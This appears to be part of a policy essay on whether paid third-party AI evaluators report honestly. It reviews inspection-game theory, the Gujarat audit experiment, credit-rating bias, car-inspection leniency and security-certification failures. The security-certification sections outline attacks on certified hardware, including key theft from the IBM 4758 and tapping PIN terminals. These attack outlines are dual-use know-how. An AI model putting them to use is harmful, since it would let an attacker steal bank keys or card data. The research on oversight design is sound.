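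*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the journal version of the paper, also tests mixtures of the two incentives. Vigilant incentives still work when 10% of the money goes to bounties, but the market collapses at 20%. If the same 1.2 is split, a 20% bounty leaves 0.96 for vigilant incentives, just below the 1 that evaluators need. A government that spent more could presumably pay some bounties too without the market collapsing.

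### Heavier penalties, fewer inspections

A government might instead leave evaluators' pay unchanged and punish unsafe developers more severely. The standard model of this is the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by cutting corners and pays a penalty of 40 if an evaluator catches it. An inspection costs the evaluator 2, and a catch earns it 10. If developers never cut corners, inspecting is a waste of money. If evaluators never inspect, cutting corners is free. The two sides can only settle where each is indifferent between its options, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, write as two fractions:

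- Rate of violations = cost of an inspection ÷ reward for a catch = 2/10, or 20%.
- Rate of inspections = gain from a violation ÷ penalty = 10/40, or 25%.

If the penalty doubles to 80, inspections fall to 12.5% and violations stay at 20%. The heavier penalty deters developers at first, but then evaluators find fewer violations and inspect less, until cutting corners is as tempting as before. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behavior.

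Ishikawa and Fontanari find that this result does not always hold. In simulations with a limited number of players who copy each other, high penalties do suppress violations, because chance fluctuations can eliminate rule-breaking, leaving no rule-breakers to copy. Very light penalties also suppress violations, while moderate ones are the least effective. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with the people they inspect, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

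In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the same game to AI models instead of companies. They trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its work, and kept adjusting the rewards to prevent either from getting stuck in bad behavior. This led to 52% fewer coding hallucinations than the best alternatives in the paper. A government can't change its payments that often, because evaluators need to know what they will earn before they hire anybody.

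The inspection game also contradicts the case against bounties, because doubling the reward for a catch to 20 cuts violations from 20% to 10%. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) found that stronger incentives for the inspector led to more violations, but the result differs because the inspector moves first in that version of the game. So whether a bounty helps may depend on whether developers can see how hard evaluators are trying.

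### Can developers see how good an evaluator is?

All of this is theory, unsupported by field data on AI evaluators. Bova and colleagues chose figures such as the 60% detection rate to illustrate the model, and they describe their own evidence as tentative. How well the model describes the real market depends on its assumptions.

The assumption that developers can judge an evaluator's quality is fairly realistic, since they negotiate access with the evaluator, meet its staff and read its earlier reports. But developers often make the important decisions about a model before the evaluator starts work, and they can't know every test in advance. Bounties should work better for surprise tests than for annual visits from a familiar team. Even Bova and colleagues concede that bounties have some appeal in the short run, when unsafe conduct is common.

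The public is in a worse position to judge. According to *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), earlier modelling found that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective regulators were, but didn't specify how users would learn this. The paper considers whether journalists could monitor regulators and inform users.

A more doubtful assumption is that a safe developer has no faults to find. If a good evaluator can always find something, bounties won't dry up however careful developers are. The collapse applies to conduct that developers can simply stop, such as skipping a required test. It applies much less to jailbreaks that nobody knows how to prevent. (Bova et al. also treat ordinary bug bounties as a different case, because companies offer them voluntarily and don't usually get punished for what people find.)

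In the journal version, cutting the number of evaluators from 50 to 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of developers to 10 weakened the effect of vigilant incentives. This matters because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

### Can the government find what evaluators miss?

Vigilant incentives depend heavily on the government discovering what evaluators miss. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it discovers only half the misses, a poor evaluator keeps its money half the time, and the payment has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make quality worthwhile. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. The most serious AI failures may be rare or slow to appear, so a low discovery rate is quite possible.

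Clark and Hadfield give an example of how such supervision can fail. The American aviation regulator let staff at aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. In 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 of these staff and reviewed the work of nine. A government that discovered misses at that rate would have to pay evaluators more than 44.

The auditing of medical device manufacturers is a more hopeful example. Several countries accept audits by the same licensed private firms, and officials check the auditors by observing some audits in person. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell whether the system worked. An AI regulator could similarly repeat a sample of evaluations itself to find bad ones before a disaster exposes them.

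Announcing these checks in advance would help. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models someone who relies on an auditor's work and commits to checking it at a certain rate. Doubling that rate doubles the auditor's effort. The effort is also proportional to the chance that the audited firm is bad, so auditors make less effort when most firms are sound. Bova and colleagues found similar complacency.

The government must also be willing to act on what it finds. Clark and Hadfield note that financial rules came to rely so heavily on credit ratings that threats to strip a rating agency of its official status were hardly credible. The same could happen in AI if only two or three evaluators can test the most capable models.

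### What if they collude?

Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of their model but acknowledge that it could overwhelm the incentives. The government's payment only has to cover the extra cost of good work, while the first developer to market might earn a fortune. A developer could easily afford to offer an evaluator more to ignore faults than the government offers for finding them. Bova and colleagues hope that having many evaluators with overlapping duties, and a government that also monitors developers, would make collusion harder.

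The model also matches each developer to an evaluator, but in a real regulatory market developers could shop around for a lenient one. If an evaluator loses 3 in fees by being strict, on top of the 1 it spends on quality, a vigilant payment of 1.2 is far too small, and the government would have to pay more than 4.

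## Do auditors report honestly when the audited firm pays them?

Auditors often don't report honestly when the audited firm pays them. They tend to be lenient when the firm wants leniency and can take its business elsewhere, though the degree of leniency varies a great deal. Economists have far more data on these auditors than on AI evaluators, because firms in many industries have hired and paid their own auditors for decades. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in India that changed who hired pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

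### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors need a new licence every two years, they can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike them off for filing false reports.

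In practice, plants shopped around for auditors and reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. For so low a fee, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

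The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves.
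- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare what auditors reported with what the plants released in both groups.

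| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus colleges' share | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found no such cluster, as they would have if plants had been spending just enough on pollution control to comply.

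The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them. So even if better auditors signed up for the new system, that can't fully explain the drop.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

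Most of the improvement came from less water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator focused on extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants only slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

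### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody knows exactly how much each of the first three parts mattered, because they started together at the same plants and the experiment was too small to test each one separately. The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a few repeat readings might do little good, because a lenient auditor would still attract clients. If somebody else assigned the auditors but nobody checked their work, a plant could pay its auditor on the side. A higher fee without checks might raise auditors' income without making their reports more honest.

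The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it came a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made reports more honest, but it began at all these plants at the same time, so some other change at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. But they observed it for only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. A reform that copied only one part of the system, such as the central fund, might not produce the same results.

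### Who pays for a credit rating?

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to default. Most of the large rating agencies charge the borrower, but a few charge investors instead, so economists can compare the two kinds of agency.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

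S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond probably brought in a higher fee or because the issuer had more to gain from a good rating. This pattern suggests favoritism, but issuers may also show more private information to an agency they hire, and those with a lot at stake have the most reason to share good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies predicted defaults relatively better after they began charging issuers, and concluded that the higher ratings were also more informative. Both favoritism and better information could have raised ratings, and data on 50-year-old bonds probably can't show how much each contributed.

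Comparisons between agencies in more recent years have reached different conclusions. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk and worse at ranking borrowers by risk than Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay for its ratings. But *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) compared S&P and Fitch, which charge issuers, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. It found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. These agencies also differ in their methods and staff, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from who pays them.

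Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, avoid this problem by studying agencies that all charge issuers. They look at loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Under one Disney loan, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An honest agency should ignore that difference in cost when it sets the rating.

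When a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, the rating agency was 26% less likely to downgrade it in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients. It also held when a collapse in commodity prices hurt some borrowers so visibly that they could hardly have hidden the bad news from the agency. This is good evidence of leniency because the result holds even within a single loan, as the cost of the next downgrade changes over time.

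Charging investors does not guarantee honesty either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters who work for investors may bias their ratings towards their client's position. An investor who already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating, just as the issuer would. An investor with a large stake in an AI developer would have a similar incentive if it paid for an evaluation.

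### Car inspections

Many governments rely on private garages to test cars' emissions. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly affects other people. Drivers therefore want a pass more than an accurate test. Similarly, a developer that bears little of the harm from its models may prefer a reassuring evaluation.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard 1998) found that drivers in California could generally get inspectors to help them pass. Inspectors could warm up the engine first or go easy on the visual check. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) reports how much this lowered failure rates. When state officials tested randomly chosen cars at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver, about 40% failed. Private inspectors failed only about 20% of similar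 cars, even though garages could have earned money by repairing cars that failed.

Garages had a good commercial reason to pass cars. Drivers were 30% more likely to choose a garage where their car had passed last time than one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits.

In one exception, new-car dealers did not go easy on recent models still under warranty. Drivers didn't have to pay for repairs to these cars, so they had less reason to want a lenient test.

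If garages are lenient because they fear losing customers, more competition should make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. Because only 7% of cars failed, that small increase means roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

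Pass rates might rise near other stations for some reason other than competition for customers, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that only test their owner's fleet, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among ordinary stations, new ones were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. The state fixed the price of a test, so a new station couldn't attract drivers with a discount.

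*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found much larger effects in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms each local market has, and about half the markets have only one. In data from more than 15 million inspections of older cars, overall pass rates at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points when a new firm arrived. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so these firms rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before.

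Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because existing firms wanted drivers to know they were lenient before drivers could choose a rival. Nearby monitoring stations later recorded about 20% more air pollution. There was no measurable effect on road accidents, perhaps because drivers who learn about a brake problem tend to fix it even if the car passes.

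The effect was strongest where the existing firm had been a monopoly, and each further rival made less difference. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small American effects. In California, having at least one rival nearby raised the pass rate only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but most garages there already had many competitors a short drive away, and one more hardly matters once many are lenient. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already compete, they also found almost no effect.

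The April 2026 draft of *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* concludes that the only solution is to give each market to a single firm. The abstract of a later 2026 version makes a weaker claim, that single firms are effective in reducing approval rates. In both versions, firms compete for the contract, but drivers can't choose between inspectors once the government has awarded it.

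### When does a reputation for honesty pay?

Auditing in Gujarat was generally poor, but some auditors did good work. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these better auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that the better auditors used their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator. An auditor's reputation for honesty was therefore worth something to a plant, but perhaps mainly because the regulator scrutinized the plant less.

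Car repair is a more encouraging case. Rasch and Waibel (2015) found that German garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge. Repair customers want an honest diagnosis because they pay for any needless work. Emissions inspectors, however, benefit from a reputation for leniency because drivers want to pass the test.

An auditor's reputation with the readers of its reports can also matter if those readers are well informed. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more interest on loans where the rating agency had a stronger reason to be lenient, which suggests that the banks partly recognized the leniency. Investors who later bought the loans did not demand the same premium. Similarly, the bias in investor-paid ratings was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

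Most companies deploying an AI model are probably closer to the second group of investors, though some large customers might act more like the banks, particularly if they run their own tests.

Penalties have a mixed record of keeping auditors honest. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but it trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them. In 2010, New York audited every inspection station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, yet stations were still more lenient where they faced more competition. In Chile, a firm that passed too many cars risked losing its right to operate, but pass rates still rose when a rival arrived.

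The two largest rating agencies reached expensive settlements with the American government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies promised to do better, but Herpfer and Maturana found them just as reluctant as before to make downgrades that would hurt their clients. This is a limited test of liability, because the settlements concerned a different product and came years after the offence. Liability worked very well in the laboratory experiment with buyers and sellers of credence goods, where sellers could not escape it.

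Broader regulation may have helped. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) examined whether issuer-paid agencies tend to follow the rating changes of investor-paid ones. They did so less after American reforms that began in 2002, and investor-paid agencies also began to follow issuer-paid ones. Other things changed in those years too, so the reforms may not explain the whole shift.

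### Can anyone check an AI evaluator's work?

The repeat readings in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat. If an evaluator reports that a model scored 62% on a fixed set of questions, another team can run the same questions on the same version of the model. If an evaluator reports that a particular jailbreak no longer works, anyone with access to the model can try it.

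A report that a model has no dangerous abilities is much harder to check. A second team that finds a dangerous ability may simply be more skilled or luckier than the first. For many risks, experts don't agree on what to measure, and there is no equivalent of the legal limit on airborne particles.

Suppose a careful evaluator finds and reports any given fault 60% of the time, and a lenient one 30% of the time. If a second team checks for one known fault, the careful evaluator will have missed it 40% of the time, so punishing every miss would be very unfair. With ten known faults to check, the regulator could penalize only evaluators who reported three or fewer. If reporting one fault doesn't affect the chance of reporting another, this rule would penalize 65% of lenient evaluators and 5% of careful ones.

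Finding even ten faults would be hard, because somebody would have to find them in the same version of the model without knowing what the evaluator found. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on 15 plants a year and measure several pollutants at each, so evidence built up quickly, whereas outside evaluators run only about two of the evaluations cited in a typical AI system card. Checking for results clustered suspiciously just below a danger threshold would be similarly hard, because there are so few models to compare.

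An accuracy bonus could also backfire in AI evaluation. If evaluators earned more when their results matched a second team's, their safest strategy would be to run the standard tests that team was likely to run. They would have less reason to try unusual attacks, which are often the most useful part of red-teaming. A bonus for faults that the second team could reproduce might avoid this, but it would have the same weakness as a bounty.

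A second team would also be hard to find. The engineering colleges that checked the audits in Gujarat were experienced and never competed for those audits. Only a few organizations can test the most capable AI models, and many of them work for the same developers or hope to. The developer would also have to give the second team the same access as the first, whereas anyone the regulator sends can test a factory chimney.

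### Few developers and few evaluators

The markets in these studies had many more buyers than AI evaluation has. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of plants, so an auditor could afford to lose one client. If an AI evaluator earns its income equally from four developers, losing one cuts that income by a quarter. The finding that rating agencies were most reluctant to hurt their more profitable clients suggests that the pressure to please clients could be stronger in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat.

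Having few evaluators might make reports more honest. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without government oversight. The Chilean monopolies were stricter than firms with rivals. A developer with only one evaluator to choose from could not threaten to hire a more lenient one.

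But Chilean drivers have to get their cars inspected, while most AI developers can still decide not to hire an evaluator. A strict evaluator with a monopoly would therefore still risk losing clients. Even if the law required evaluation, a developer would have far more bargaining power than a driver because it controls access to the model.

Price competition could make dishonest reporting worse. Governments in New York and Chile fixed the price of a car inspection, so garages there had no reason to undercut each other. Auditors in Gujarat could compete on price under the old system, and plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements. AI evaluators can compete on price too, and a developer that mainly wants a report to show others has little reason to pay for a thorough test.

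## Did security certification make certified products safer?

There is little evidence that security certification made products safer. Some certified products have failed against very simple attacks, and websites with the best-known privacy seal were more likely to mistreat their visitors than websites without one. This record matters for AI because security testers, unlike the engineers who measured chimney gases in Gujarat, look for faults that other people are trying to exploit. Many security testers also work for the companies whose products they test.

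### Who suffers when security fails?

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

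These countries also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if banks protect their systems mainly when they bear the losses. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers being used to attack others.

The first company into a software market can often lock in its customers, so Anderson considers it perfectly rational to ship early and fix the security later. AI developers in a race have a similar reason to release a model before it is ready.

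### Lemons

Certificates are meant to help buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. The standard explanation of what happens when buyers can't tell is George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In Anderson and Fuloria's version, in *Certification and Evaluation*, a town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are lemons worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which but the buyers don't, so a buyer might offer the average value of $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price unless they have to, so nearly all the cars left on the market are lemons, and the price falls to $1,000.

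An honest inspector could bring good cars back to the market by certifying them, and a slightly lenient one might too. Suppose owners of good cars would accept $1,800, and the inspector passes every good car and ten of the fifty lemons. Certified cars are worth $1,833 on average, so owners of good cars still sell. If the inspector passes fifteen lemons, the average falls to $1,769 and those owners stop selling again.

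This assumes that buyers know how lenient the inspector is. If they believe every certified car is good, they will pay $2,000 for one. A certificate is then worth $1,000 to the owner of a lemon, and a dishonest inspector can charge the owner for it. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that certification works only if a certificate costs less for a good seller to obtain than for a bad one.

### Silver bullets

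In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that sellers of security, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, often don't know how good their products are. The maker of a burglar alarm can show that it beeps, but can't easily show that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not settle the question, because he might be incompetent or lie about the result, and the next burglar would try something else.

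Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of what they are trading:

| | Buyers know | Buyers don't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers know** | Ordinary goods | Used cars ("lemons") |
| **Sellers don't know** | Insurance ("limes") | Security ("silver bullets") |

Sellers know more than buyers in the used-car market, and buyers know more than sellers in insurance. Grigg describes security as a market for silver bullets, where neither side knows enough to make a sensible decision. He thinks people buy security products mainly because they fear blame. After a breach, rivals and journalists will ask why the victim lacked some product that everyone else had, so companies are safest buying what everyone else buys and calling it best practice. A company that tries something new pays more and looks foolish if it fails. The standard set of products therefore changes slowly, even when critics have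 found weaknesses in it. Grigg supports this with theory and anecdotes rather than data.

AI evaluation has some of both problems. A developer knows which tests it ran, which faults it left unfixed and what it omitted from the system card, but its customers don't. This part of the market resembles the used-car market, and an honest auditor with good access could help a great deal. But neither the developer nor the evaluator knows which jailbreak somebody will invent next month. Grigg's account therefore fits better on the question that matters most for safety, which is whether a model will hold up against people who attack it. Making evaluators more honest would help much less with that question.

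Grigg's theory also suggests that developers would all hire the same evaluators to run the same familiar tests. The same outside evaluators do appear in different developers' system cards, but a shortage of capable evaluators would explain this just as well.

### Testing the wrong thing

A product can pass every test and still be easy to attack if the seller helps choose the tests. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a certain time but did not cover "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer until the pins jump out of the way. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to open easily with bumping and similar techniques. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that the lock makers had in effect written the standards and tested their locks against threats the locks could already withstand.

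The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, made this kind of mistake easy. Each evaluation follows a "protection profile", a document that sets out which threats the product should resist. After vendors lobbied, the profiles for electronic signature devices in Europe were aimed at smartcards. A smartcard has no trustworthy screen of its own, so malicious software on the user's computer could get the card to sign something its owner never intended to.

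Certificates can also cover too little of a product. One version of Windows received its certificate in a stripped-down form, for computers without disks, that few customers would have wanted. The Common Criteria also worked poorly for software that needs regular updates, and AI models change at least as often as operating systems do.

The IBM 4758, a device banks used to guard their encryption keys, was the first product to earn the highest grade under an American standard called FIPS-140. Tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it from intruders. But the certificate did not cover the software that controlled how banks could use the keys. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain how an attacker could use that software to steal the keys.

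The device protected its most valuable keys with strong 112-bit encryption, but it also let users create weak 56-bit keys. In 2001 an attacker could find two of these weak keys in two days by trying every possible key. The software then let the attacker join them into a 112-bit key, which it treated as strong. The attacker could have the device export the valuable keys encrypted under this new key, and then decrypt them.

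The laboratory's physical tests appear to have been rigorous, but most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate covered only the hardware, and IBM made little effort to tell them. An AI certificate could mislead customers in the same way if an evaluator tested a model only in a chat window and a bank then connected it to customers' accounts.

### Laboratories that kept their licences

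Under an older American scheme, the Orange Book, government engineers tested the products the government meant to use. They had no reason to go easy on a vendor, but an evaluation often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market.

Europe developed a different system, in which vendors paid commercial laboratories to do most of the testing, and the Common Criteria adopted it. Vendors could now look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Anderson calls this the "critical perverse incentive".

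The scheme's designers saw the danger and added two safeguards. A government body, not the laboratory, grants the certificate, and that body can withdraw a laboratory's licence for poor work. But as of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they were losing business.

Governments also had reasons not to challenge evaluations. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers spend at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could accept the result and make roads somewhat less safe, or challenge it and undermine confidence in its own laboratories. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain accepted the result.

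The laboratories' clean disciplinary record could reflect either leniency or good work. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory, but disputed cases are likely to be worse than average. He is also an author of all three papers, and none of them compares certified products with similar uncertified ones. The papers provide good evidence that a certificate could be worth very little, but they can't show how often that happened.

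### The PIN terminals

A criminal who tampers with a shop's card terminal can capture a customer's PIN and card details, then use a copy of the card at a cash machine that still reads magnetic strips. The protection profile for British terminals therefore specified that tampering with a single terminal should cost at least $25,000.

Murdoch and his colleagues found that tampering with card terminals was trivial. One terminal, the Ingenico i3300, sent PINs and card details unencrypted along an internal line. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto the line and hide a recording device in a compartment at the back. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

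Vendors had advertised these terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and its report, both of which should have been public, but received neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but no government body had reviewed the evaluation or issued a certificate. APACS, the banks' trade association, had sponsored the tests and kept the results confidential. It described the terminals as "evaluated" rather than "certified", and most shoppers probably didn't notice the difference.

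GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme, said it was not responsible because nobody had applied for a certificate. APACS kept the laboratory's name secret, which protected the laboratory from discipline and public ridicule.

The banks used the system's supposed security against their customers. If a thief used somebody's PIN, the bank could argue that the customer must have been careless or in on the fraud. It could ask a court to rely on the certification while refusing to disclose the report, so the customer's experts could not examine it. Anderson and Fuloria report that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the new cards arrived. Fraud rises for many reasons, but the banks had less incentive to prevent losses they could pass on to customers.

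An AI developer could cause similar confusion by announcing that an unnamed outside firm had evaluated its model. Readers would not know whether the firm had tested the right things or whether anyone had checked its work.

### TRUSTe

The best numerical evidence comes from websites. TRUSTe charged companies up to $7,999 a year for a seal showing that their websites met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited each site, signed up with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed any programs on offer to check for spyware.

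| | Websites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

So a website with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a website's popularity and type, and when he compared only websites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

This is adverse selection, in which the keenest buyers are the ones the seller should worry about most. A dishonest website has more to gain from looking honest, and a seal may cost it much less than giving up spyware. Good companies founded TRUSTe, and none of the 28 websites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified websites were untrustworthy. This count includes more websites than the table, so the percentages differ. Edelman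 suggests that visitors were slow to notice the decline, which let bad websites profit from a reputation good ones had earned.

TRUSTe seldom punished the websites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a website to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified website had to make changes first. Both TRUSTe and Edelman may be right. If the applicants started out much worse than average, certification could have improved each website a little and still left the certified group worse than average. Edelman did not compare the same websites before and after certification, so he can't say whether it made them safer.

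SiteAdvisor also measured different things from TRUSTe. TRUSTe's seal set no limits on junk mail or bundled software, so a website could flood its visitors with email without breaking the seal's rules. Visitors, however, probably thought the seal meant the website was safe. SiteAdvisor's commercial interests are also relevant because Edelman sat on its advisory board.

BBBOnLine, a rival certifier, also charged the websites it certified, but its results were quite different from TRUSTe's. It examined applicants more carefully and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 websites in the sample were untrustworthy; at TRUSTe's rate, about 15 would have been. The difference between BBBOnLine's websites and uncertified ones could be due to chance. Among websites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnLine's did slightly worse than uncertified ones, but that could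 also be chance.

The stricter seal, BBBOnLine, had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

### SOC 2 reports

Similar complaints have surfaced in the newer market for SOC 2 reports, which companies that store other firms' data often have to show their customers. An accountant examines the company's controls over that data, and the company pays for the report. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, created these reports in 2011.

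Dozens of software firms now sell tools that automatically collect the evidence for SOC 2 reports, and some refer their customers to accountants who will sign the report. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) quotes several accountants who complain that these firms promise results in weeks or even hours, and that this pushes accountants to cut corners. One of them says some reports are identical apart from the client's name and logo. The accountants quoted compete with these cheaper services, so they have an interest in criticizing them. The software firms reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible.

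The most serious allegations concern Delve, a startup founded in 2023. One of its founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Two months later, in *Delve* (2026), an anonymous group writing as DeepDelver accused the company of making up evidence and drafting the auditors' conclusions for them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that, by the group's count, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denies the allegations. It is hard to believe that almost 500 companies had the same risks, even though companies that use the same software will produce similar paperwork.

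The AICPA has since tightened its checks. Accounting firms already review each other's work, and the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for the reviewers. If a firm's timetable looks unrealistic, reviewers will often compare about five of its reports. If the reports, risk assessments and tests are all the same, the work fails professional standards. This check is sensible and takes little effort, and an AI regulator could use it too. However, it detects copying much more easily than careless work that is worded differently each time.

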